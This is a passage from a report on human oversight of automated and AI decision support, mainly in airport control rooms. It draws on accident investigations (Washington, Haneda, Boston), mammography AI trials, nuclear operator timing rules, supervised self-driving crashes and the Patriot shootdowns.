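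Direct evidence from control rooms is scarce. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent studies on situation awareness, trust or explanations. Only seven covered explanations, and only 11 of the 25 involved users in evaluating the system. The only air traffic control study covered neither trust nor explanations. Researchers typically measured trust by asking operators how much they trusted the system, a method that would have given misleading results for Skitka's student participants.

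### What the alternatives cost in time

Designers can show how uncertain each recommendation is instead of explaining it. Suppose the tool marks 40 of its 100 storm recommendations as doubtful, and 16 of its 20 errors are among them. Checking only those 40 takes 160 minutes, instead of 400 for all 100, and covers 80% of the errors. Reading the mark takes a second or two. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately, with better calibration and resolution, when the wording reflected the model's own confidence.

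The mark is useful only if the tool is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A tool with no information about the repaired loader may be very confident in 10:15. Users may also assume that recommendations without a mark need no checking, and would then miss the four errors among those 60.

Showing users the limits of valid use deals with some of these cases. A display could state that the tool has no data on diverted traffic, or show a warning whenever lightning closes the ramp. Either message also takes only seconds to read, although the check it prompts takes longer. A general notice may not be enough. In the diversion study, most of the pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover, although they had heard that the tool used only its table. A warning that appears when the limit matters should work better, but designers can program it only for limits they know about.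 The tool could instead stop giving advice outside its limits. That would prevent people from following bad advice, but they would have to do the whole task by hand, often in the busiest hours.

Asking people to decide first takes the most time during operations. If forming an order takes three minutes and comparing it with the tool's takes one, 20 recommendations an hour would require 80 minutes of work. Doing both steps for one recommendation in ten, and reviewing the others for one minute each, would take 26 minutes. The two independent decisions an hour would also regularly sample how often the person and the tool disagree. Runway operations leave no time for either independent decisions or these reviews.

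*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gives some evidence that people follow wrong advice from an AI less often when they have to think before using it, for instance by giving their own answer first, than when they simply see an explanation. The study's 199 participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an airport that chose its tools by user satisfaction might reject the more effective ones.

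The Mars-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues is less relevant to this question than it seems, because all the participants gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's, with no comparison group that saw the AI's first.

Training on a tool's known failures adds almost nothing to the time each decision takes, and it helped Woroch and colleagues' volunteers when they were busy. Hobbs and Li also describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers, which an amateur team with three fairly weak laptops won partly because it had practised recognising the programs' weaknesses. One tournament is weak evidence, but it is a good example of functional specificity because the winners had learned which program to trust in which position.

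Teaching 100 controllers about the tool's failures in a half-day course takes 400 working hours out of the roster. The airport has to know those failures first, and it would have to revise the course whenever engineers retrained the model. If an update made the tool more accurate in thunderstorms but less accurate in fog, controllers who had learned the old weakness would check the wrong recommendations.

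## Do several organisations together catch more errors or fewer?

At an airport, a wrong target time or a risky clearance usually passes several people before anyone acts on it. The handler, the airline, the controller and the crew can each object, so one may catch an error that another misses. This gives less protection if they tend to miss the same errors.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that two people check a machine's recommendations and each misses 40% of the errors, like the reviewer in earlier examples. Then

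share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two people each miss 40% of errors and their checks are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both. If they read the same display and make the same assumptions, the second may miss everything the first missed, so up to 40% of errors get through, as many as with one checker.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Suppose that nobody can see one error in five, because it comes from a gap in data they all share, and that each checker independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each person still misses 40% overall, but extra checkers soon stop helping:

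| Checkers | Errors missed if checks are independent | If one error in five is invisible to all | If checks are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 20.3% | 40% |

A fifth person reading the same data could hardly improve on 20.3%. Someone who could see the stands from a window might.

A second checker can make things worse. One person checking alone might miss 40% of errors, while two people might each miss 65% because they rely on each other. If the two miss errors independently, 42% get past both, more than one person alone would miss. This could happen with SMART's reroutes, which specialists near Washington review before local staff see them. Adding checkers also means that more good advice is refused. If two people each wrongly refuse 2% of good advice, together they refuse almost 4%.

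Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that two-pilot crews were no better than single pilots at avoiding automation bias. Adding people therefore does not necessarily catch more errors. But two pilots have the same instruments, training and procedures, so their checks are about as similar as any in aviation. The finding is weak evidence about a dispatcher and a tower controller, who see different things.

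### How controllers check colleagues and tools

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. British controllers belong to a watch, a team that regularly works the same shifts, so they get to know how their colleagues work. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unsaid when agreeing how to hand over an aircraft, and take shortcuts that get it through the sector faster and with less fuel. With someone newly qualified or unfamiliar, they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly.

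Each controller has to train and qualify for a particular sector, so even a stranger at the next desk has passed the same tests. Controllers also notice how busy their colleagues are, so they know when to interrupt and when to make a handover easier.

Controllers treat their tools in a similar way. They learn from experience and colleagues' stories which unusual cases require checking a tool. When in doubt, they compare it with other tools, and they are trained never to base a decision on tools alone. One conflict-detection tool works from the clearances that controllers have issued, so a controller has reason to check on the radar that the aircraft is following its clearance. The radar is a useful check because it draws on different data, whereas two tools using the same clearances would agree even when both were wrong.

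An AI agent could disturb these habits, whether it controlled a sector under supervision or only recommended actions. Controllers can tell when a colleague is new or struggling, but software looks the same however long it has been in use, and it may give no sign that the traffic has gone beyond what it can handle. An update could also change its behaviour overnight, after controllers in neighbouring sectors had learned what to expect. Controllers would also need something to replace the baseline that human qualifications provide. Procter and Rouncefield argue that designers should help controllers judge an agent's behaviour as it works, instead of leaving all the adapting to them.

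Neither room used an agent, so these are inferences from how people treat each other and their current tools. The study also did not count how many errors colleagues caught. Accident investigations show more clearly what each person knew when a check could have worked.

The next three events all involved automatic warnings and people in different organisations who each had part of the information. None is known to have involved AI. Investigators studied these events because something had gone wrong, so we cannot tell from them how often shared checking succeeds.

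### Washington: an alert 26 seconds before the collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet was approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport while an Army helicopter flew a published route that passed close to the approach. No procedure kept helicopters on that route apart from aeroplanes on the approach. Controllers relied mainly on visual separation, in which the helicopter crew reports seeing the aeroplane and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

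One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that the tower had combined the two positions for more than five hours. Wilson (2026), presenting the human performance findings, said the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. The workload eased when one or two helicopters left, then grew again in the last 90 seconds.

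Each of those involved had a different part of the picture:

- The controller could see both aircraft on radar, but wrongly expected the helicopter crew to have this particular jet in sight.
- The helicopter crew received one message about the jet and no update. They were also above the route's maximum altitude, and the Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be off.
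- The jet's crew received no message about the helicopter.
- The supervisor had been in that position for over two hours and had no procedure for weighing the risk of leaving the two jobs combined.

The aircraft were also on separate frequencies. Both crews could hear the controller, but neither could hear the other's replies. A pilot who hears only the controller's side of a conversation has less chance of noticing that the other crew has misunderstood something.

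The conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller should then have warned both crews and, if possible, suggested how to avoid a collision, but did neither. In the earlier runway example, a controller with a working alert needed 24 seconds from the alert to the end of the manoeuvre. The timings in that example were illustrative and the manoeuvre was different, but they suggest that this controller had little time to decide whether the alert mattered.

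It was natural to wonder about the alert, because it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was and often went off at this airport. Wilson raises the concern, based on judgement rather than measurement, that controllers at this tower had become desensitised. Wickens and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation at en-route centres, but controllers there had often begun to act before the alert sounded, unlike the controller in this case.

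In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB placed most of the blame on earlier causes, including the position of the helicopter route and the reliance on visual separation. It also listed the tower team's loss of situation awareness and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane.

### Haneda: a warning that three controllers did not register

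On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed on a Coast Guard aircraft that was waiting on runway 34R at Tokyo's Haneda Airport. Five of the six people in the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 people in the Airbus escaped. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) gives the timing of the accident to the second.

| Time | What happened | What people understood |
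|---|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | The tower controller clears the Airbus to land | Controller and Airbus crew expect an empty runway |
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells the Coast Guard crew they are "number one" and to taxi to holding point C5 | The captain takes this as permission to enter the runway |
| 17:46:13 | The Coast Guard aircraft passes the holding point | The controller does not know |
| 17:46:20 | A warning appears on the tower's displays | The three controllers nearest the problem do not register it |
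| 17:47:12 | A coordinator at the radar facility asks the tower about the Airbus | The tower controller does not understand the question |
| 17:47:27 | The aircraft collide | |

Aviation's standard check, in which the crew reads back an instruction, did not catch the misunderstanding. The Coast Guard's first officer correctly repeated the instruction to go to C5, and the controller confirmed that there was no mistake. A readback shows that a crew heard an instruction, but the captain later remembered being told to line up on the runway and wait. He thought the controller was giving his flight priority because it was carrying earthquake relief supplies. He did not know that the controller had looked at the flight plan and decided that it did not need priority, and the controller did not know what he was assuming.

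The warning was on display for 67 seconds before the collision, far longer than the alert in Washington. It turned the runway yellow on the screen but made no sound, whereas a similar system at New Chitose, where the military runs the tower, had used three levels of sound since 2013. All three controllers had stopped expecting anything useful from the system because it often gave false warnings. The tower had no rule for responding to a warning and no training on the system. The three controllers were not independent checks, because they discounted the same signal for the same reasons, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

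Other work also took the tower controller's attention. Two seconds before the Coast Guard aircraft crossed the holding point, the radar facility asked the tower to accept arrivals closer together. The controller checked the departures due in the next 15 minutes, refused, and told a colleague. The controller then noticed a stationary aircraft on a taxiway and remembered that two airliners had touched in a similar situation at another runway six months earlier.

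Haneda had a position for monitoring aircraft on the tower controller's behalf. But nobody had assigned the person in that position to runway 34R, and the Japan Transport Safety Board's second interim report (2025), published in Japanese, explains that they normally watched a different runway.

The coordinator at the radar facility, in another room, saw on a display of the airport surface that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway. The coordinator wondered whether the Airbus would break off its landing and asked the tower what was happening with it, but did not mention the Coast Guard aircraft. The Airbus looked normal from the tower, so the question made no sense there. "There is an aircraft on 34R" would have been clearer, though perhaps too late, because the Airbus was at about 100 feet and 15 seconds from the collision.

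In the Airbus, two pilots were flying and a third sat behind them, but none saw the other aircraft until their own landing lights lit it up. The lights visible from behind the other aircraft were all white, like the runway lights around it. Investigators have since placed an aircraft of the same type on another runway at night to test how visible it is.

The second interim report, from December 2025, has still not reached a conclusion about the causes. It compares the runway warning with a conflict alert in a 2001 accident off Yaizu, in which an airliner swerved to avoid another, injuring passengers and cabin crew. In both cases, controllers had an alert but no rules for responding to it, and nobody had taught them when it might fail. The board is also studying how towers could make better use of what other controllers notice.

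### Boston: three people watching the same small plane

NTSB Reports (2026), an independent website, reproduces the NTSB's preliminary account of what happened on 20 June 2026 at Boston's Logan Airport, where runways 27 and 33L cross. A controller told an American Airlines Boeing 737 to line up on runway 27 and wait, and cleared a Delta Airbus A319 to land on 33L behind a small Pilatus. Once the Pilatus had landed, at 11:33:43, the controller cleared the American jet to take off ahead of the Delta flight.

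The American crew began to roll 23 seconds later, but stopped when a warning indicated that the aircraft was not set up correctly for take-off. They checked the flaps, trim, parking brake and speedbrake, decided that the warning was probably false, and started again at 11:34:37. That was sensible from inside the cockpit, but the clearance was now 54 seconds old, the Delta jet was close to landing, and no one had told the tower about the delay.

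The controller saw what looked like the start of a take-off, then turned back to the Pilatus, which had to leave 33L before the Delta jet arrived. A second controller, whose job included monitoring the first, was writing flight strips and also watching the Pilatus. The supervisor had been searching the logs for an earlier incident, but heard the controller hurrying the Pilatus and looked towards its taxiway. All three were paying attention to the Pilatus rather than to the aircraft that had seemed to be taking off.

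The Delta captain caught the problem. He had heard American's clearance, seen the American jet creep forward and stop, and told his first officer that he would watch it. When it began to accelerate again, he called for a go-around. The first officer, who was flying, could not see the American jet because a window pillar blocked the view. The aircraft came within about 670 feet of each other.

Automatic systems helped little. The Delta crew had no TCAS alert. The tower's ground surveillance system sounded an alarm, but the second controller and the supervisor both remembered hearing it after the go-around had begun. The first controller looked out, saw the Pilatus leaving the runway as instructed, and was confused. "American 3161 where are you going?" the controller asked, according to CNN's *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*. The controller normally tilted a flight's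 paper strip after clearing it for take-off, but this strip was straight, which suggested that the flight had not been cleared.

The red runway status lights on runway 27 went out as the Pilatus was about to pass the intersection and came on again when the Delta jet was on final approach. Neither American pilot remembered seeing them lit. The preliminary account does not give the exact time the lights came back on, so the crew may have started before or after that.

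In two events at New York's Kennedy Airport, people in one organisation caught an error made in another. In January 2023 the crew of an American Boeing 777 taxied across the wrong runway, where a Delta jet had just begun its take-off. The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024) reports that interruptions and multitasking had distracted the three crew members. None of them noticed the mistake, but a controller did and cancelled the Delta take-off. In April 2024 one controller cleared a Swiss Airbus for take-off while another cleared four airliners to cross the same runway. The Swiss pilots saw the traffic and stopped, according to the NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City and Burbank, California* (2024).

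In Boston and in both New York cases, someone in a different place, with a different view, stopped an error that people working side by side had missed. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. An extra checker is most useful when they are unlikely to miss the same errors as the others.

### Partial views and unannounced changes

Everyone at Boston could have found out where the American jet was, but the tower did not know what its crew intended. The crew had stopped, were checking something, and meant to go again without asking. A short radio call would have told the tower this. A rule that a take-off clearance lapses if the crew stops after starting to use it might also have done so, though it would add some radio calls to a busy frequency.

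Target times at an airport have the same weakness. A controller who sees an off-block time of 10:15 knows when the handler expects to finish, but not whether the handler is confident, is waiting for a part, or has not looked at the screen for ten minutes. An airline dispatcher may decide to hold a flight for connecting passengers and tell the handler before the tower, so for a few minutes the tower's sequence is still based on a plan the airline has dropped.

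Automation can produce unannounced changes much faster than people can. If sequencing software swaps two flights and swaps them back 90 seconds later, a handler who saw only the first message may send the tug to the wrong stand. It would help if each changed time showed who or what changed it, when, and why. A controller would treat "10:15, camera prediction, loader stopped, 9:40" differently from "10:15, confirmed by ramp crew, 9:52". But most changes don't need this attention, and showing reasons for all of them could hide the few that do.

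### Conflicting aims

Better information cannot remove disagreements about what the operation is for. At Reagan National, federal law allowed 67 scheduled take-offs and landings an hour. According to Soper, some airlines chose to group their flights into the first and last half hours of a two-hour block, and the tower at times had to handle 80 or more take-offs and landings an hour.

Radar controllers sending arrivals to the airport routinely spaced them more closely than the tower had asked. To cope, tower controllers moved some arrivals to runway 33, whose approach ran close to the helicopter route. Each step solved an immediate problem for someone, but together they put more airliners near helicopters. The NTSB listed the arrival rate and the airlines' scheduling among the factors contributing to the collision.

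Tower staff can spot a hazard, but this does not help if the organisation able to remove it declines to act. After a near-collision at the same place in 2013, tower staff formed a working group, which helicopter operators could attend only by invitation. The group proposed moving or removing the route. The FAA chose not to, and also rejected a proposal to mark trouble spots on the helicopter chart.

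Conflicting aims can also distort the data that people share. In A-CDM, a target off-block time is supposed to be a forecast, but it also affects a flight's place in the queue, so a handler may have reasons to report something else. Suppose that each minute an aircraft is ready after its target costs the handler *L*, and each minute it is ready before the target costs *E*. The handler's expected cost is lowest with a target for which

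probability of being ready by the target = *L* ÷ (*L* + *E*)

Suppose two handlers each have an aircraft that is equally likely to be ready at any moment from 10:00 to 10:20. The first handler's contract penalises missed targets, so for it a minute of lateness is three times as bad as a minute of waiting. Its best target is 10:15, which it will meet 75% of the time. The second handler faces no penalty and can revise its target, but its airline hates waiting for a runway place. If a minute of waiting is three times as bad as a minute of lateness, its best target is 10:05. The software therefore gives the second flight a place ten minutes ahead of the first, although both are in the same condition.

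This argument is theoretical, and airport manuals cannot show how often anyone does it. Arlanda's manual makes it possible, because a handler can restore an earlier time after the platform has calculated a later one. An airport could check its own records for the pattern. If targets were honest median estimates, aircraft would be ready by their target times on about half of flights, whoever handled them. In the example, the first handler would be ready on time for 75% of its flights and the second for 25%.

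An AI model trained on past turnarounds could correct for each handler's reporting habits, but this might work only until handlers noticed and adjusted their reports again. Changing the incentives would last longer. For instance, a handler who reports a delay early could keep a better place in the queue than one who reports it at the last minute. Cameras at the stand provide an estimate that doesn't rely on handlers' reports, but handlers may object, with some reason, that cameras miss causes of delay away from the stand, such as a crew member who is still on a connecting flight.

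### Who may stop the operation

A person who notices an error also needs the authority to act on it, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. The Delta captain could break off the landing without asking. The coordinator at Haneda could only ask the tower over a speaker, and the rules for using it did not require the tower to answer at once. At Überlingen, Karlsruhe's controller saw the conflict but had to reach Zurich before acting.

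A Japanese railway accident shows how the authority to act can shift in practice to someone who is not watching. In June 2023 a single-car train on the Tosa Kuroshio line ran into earth that heavy rain had washed onto the track, though nobody was hurt. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2025) found that rainfall had already reached the level at which trains had to stop. The dispatcher was supposed to impose the restriction promptly, but by custom waited for a manager's instruction. The manager, who was supposed to be watching the rain gauge, was discussing the operating plan some distance away. Nobody warned the driver, who ran at normal speed.

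If an AI system sends the same warning to the tower, the airline and the handler, each could reasonably think that someone else will decide. This could happen every day unless the message names one person who has to respond and states what happens if that person does not.

One remedy is to let many people stop an action but only a few start one. This suits decisions with a safe default, such as keeping an aircraft at its stand, better than it suits others. Breaking off a landing usually takes some extra minutes and fuel, but rejecting a take-off at high speed can send an aircraft off the end of the runway. Giving too many people the power to stop an action could also bring a busy airport to a halt, since each person adds false alarms.

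A stop signal with full authority can still fail. At New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, a fire truck drove onto a runway and collided with an Air Canada Express jet, killing the jet's two pilots. Until about three seconds before the impact, red lights had warned that the runway was in use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Missed Warnings, Flawed Communication at Play in LaGuardia Crash* (2026).

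### The case for sharing data

Shared data gave people a chance to catch the error in some of these events. The Haneda coordinator noticed the Coast Guard aircraft only because the radar facility had a picture of the runways. Without that picture, nobody outside the tower could have asked the question. In the Washington case, the NTSB listed "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor. If they had pooled their records of close encounters, the helicopter route might have been harder to defend. The board has asked the FAA for a public database of such encounters.

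Sharing plans can also prevent the rush that makes errors likely. The FAA had installed a system at Washington that assigns arriving aircraft times to reach a given point, but had not activated it for Reagan National. American Airlines testified that the system "smooths out the volume" at other hubs. The airline has an interest in predictable arrivals, but the NTSB reached a similar view and recommended using the system fully.

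Arlanda's automatic off-block update is an everyday example of a useful cross-check in A-CDM. It starts from the landing time, which comes from a different source than the handler's estimate, so it can expose an error the handler has not noticed. This is much more valuable than showing the handler's estimate to more people.

Sharing also has drawbacks. Putting Washington's helicopters and airliners on one frequency would have let each crew hear the other, but it would also have crowded the channel, and two people talking at once can block each other. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study the change rather than order it. When organisations share a prediction, an error in it reaches all of them at once. If the airline, handler and tower all plan from one AI estimate of 10:15, their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

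Airports can share observations widely and still keep some judgements separate. The handler could enter an off-block time before seeing the camera system's prediction, and the platform could flag flights on which the two differ by more than, say, five minutes. Most flights would need no further action, but when one was flagged, the tower would learn of the disagreement in time to call the ramp.

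## What hospitals, nuclear plants, cars and weapons show about human oversight

The aviation evidence described so far comes mostly from simulators, accident investigations and records of alerts. None of it compares working airports with and without an AI system. Swedish hospitals have made that kind of comparison with more than 100,000 patients. Nuclear regulators have rules on how quickly a person can be expected to act. Investigators have also examined deaths caused by cars and missile systems that people were supervising.

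### Wrong advice about mammograms

Radiologists who read screening mammograms decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. They have no fixed deadline, but they work fast. In the Swedish experiment *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, double-reading an examination took an average of 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it. With AI, sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists flagged) fell by 7%, and specificity (the share of healthy women they passed) rose by 28%.

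In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and told them that an AI system had suggested a category for each one. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

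| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When given wrong advice, they resisted it better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

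Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Their scores may reflect help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these ratings.

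Experience may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without an AI system's marks for aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated them as clear in 19 of 30 readings, with or without the marks.

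### Why AI still helped in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 women in the usual-reading group. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings.

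A screening programme could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval makes an increase of more than 18% with AI unlikely. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same.

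Both sets of results can be true because Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy when the advice was wrong, while MASAI measured the outcome over all the advice, most of which may have been good. For example, the inexperienced radiologists might have rated 70% of mammograms correctly alone. Given their scores in the experiment, the advice would then improve their overall accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about one time in six. They would still follow most of the wrong suggestions. Skitka's students similarly did better overall with an aid, even though they usually obeyed its wrong instructions.

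The two systems also gave advice differently. In the experiment, the radiologist saw a finished answer. In MASAI, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two readers. Readers could see the score from the start, but the software did not show its marks on suspicious places until the end of the reading, so readers first searched the image themselves. They could also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

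The radiologists also often rejected the software's advice. The software labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9%.

The trial cannot show which of these features mattered, because no group saw the marks from the start. Readers could also have done worse on the cancers that the software missed, despite the overall gain. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers caught a median of 71% of such cancers unaided and 39% with AI. The test was small and contained an unusually high share of errors, but it suggests that people may be more likely to miss a problem when a machine marks nothing.

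MASAI is better evidence than the colonoscopy study because it had a randomised comparison group. At an airport, it applies best to planning work such as SMART's reroutes, where a specialist has minutes and could look at the weather before seeing the software's route. It is weak evidence about runway conflicts. Hospitals can find out from biopsies and cancer registries who was right, but a traffic manager who refuses a reroute may never learn how it would have gone.

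Without that kind of follow-up, a poor system can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reviews a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily notice the pattern. A controller who sees conflict alerts one at a time has the same difficulty.

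### How long nuclear operators get

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, the operators have to identify the fault from alarms and instruments and bring the plant to a safe state. Regulators do not let designers rely on operators to do this quickly. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says automatic systems should keep a facility safe for about 30 minutes without human help. The 30 minutes start when the control room shows operators that a safety system is needed.

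ONR's reasoning for the 30 minutes is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand what has happened. The figure is not based on measurements of how long operators take.

Suppose a crew needs 18 minutes to diagnose a fault and plan a response, and six more to carry it out, so they could finish at minute 24. Designers can normally count on the crew's actions only from minute 30, so they plan for the crew to finish at minute 36. If the safety system has to be running by minute 50, the design has 14 minutes to spare. If it has to be running by minute 25, the designers should automate the action, even though this crew could finish with a minute left.

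Operators may act earlier. They can start a safety system or repair one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island, operators who had misunderstood the reactor's state cut back its emergency cooling within minutes.

ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. A crane driver may get credit for stopping a load in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the crane, the fault is obvious and the right response is always to stop. A tower controller who is working the traffic by hand and orders a go-around is in a similar position. If software ran the sequence and the controller only watched, one reason for the exception would no longer apply, because the controller would not already be engaged in the task.

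The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts more weight on measurement. Its 2016 review guidance requires a plant to show that operators can act correctly in the time available, with a margin for error. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible mistake. Someone other than the original analysts then checks the time estimate, and all the plant's crews perform the task in real time in a full simulator.

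Suppose operators have 20 minutes to complete an action that is estimated to take 12, and recovering from the worst single mistake takes another 5. In a simulation, five crews finish in 9, 10, 11, 12 and 16 minutes. Their average of 11.6 minutes is within the estimate, but the action fails the test because the slowest crew would need 21 minutes with recovery time included. The plant then has to change its design or procedures, and should consider automation if people still cannot do the task in time. The simulation also has to include the conditions in which the real fault could occur, which Boeing's tests of MCAS left out.

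The guidance is engineering practice, and serious faults are too rare to show how often real crews would meet their times. Airports can borrow the method, even though a 30-minute allowance is impossible on a runway. They could add a margin to the slowest team's time, and automate or redesign any task for which the total exceeds the time available. A full test would have to include the radio calls and the aircraft's response as well as the controller's decision.

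### Drivers who are supposed to watch the road

The person supervising a self-driving car has only seconds to take over. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. An employee was sitting behind the wheel to intervene if necessary.

The NTSB investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it identified the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. It warned the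 operator 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up roughly a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about operator complacency. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one some months earlier, and rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars.

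Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter, and the braking system prevented the collision in 17. The operator was therefore almost the only protection against a software error. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. This division of blame is much like those Elish describes.

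Ordinary drivers have similar trouble. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to assess, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash. The report covers only crashes, so it does not show how often drivers step in successfully.

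Many cars now check whether the driver is paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. Warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond fell by about two-thirds after the first week. The drivers had learned to respond quickly, but some did other things between warnings.

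People can watch an automated system closely and still fail to step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected their car to avoid it.

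Driver monitoring therefore helps with attention, but neither study shows that it reduces crashes on public roads. An airport that tracked controllers' eyes could have the same problem, because a controller may look at an aircraft on the runway and assume the software has accounted for it. Controllers are better trained than most drivers and know the traffic as a whole, but they have to reach a pilot by radio, whereas a driver can brake directly.

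### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot crew protects an area from missiles and aircraft. The Patriot system tracks and classifies each object and can fire at it automatically or wait for the crew's approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16.

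On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004) explains that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself.

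The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not check their display against a wider picture of the air traffic. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

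On 2 April, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer still had authority, but the default setting had changed the effect of the order.

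The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriots had performed well against the nine ballistic missiles they engaged. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, and many batteries could detect each one, which gave the systems millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. With three million chances, for example, an error rate of one in a million would still produce three false targets.

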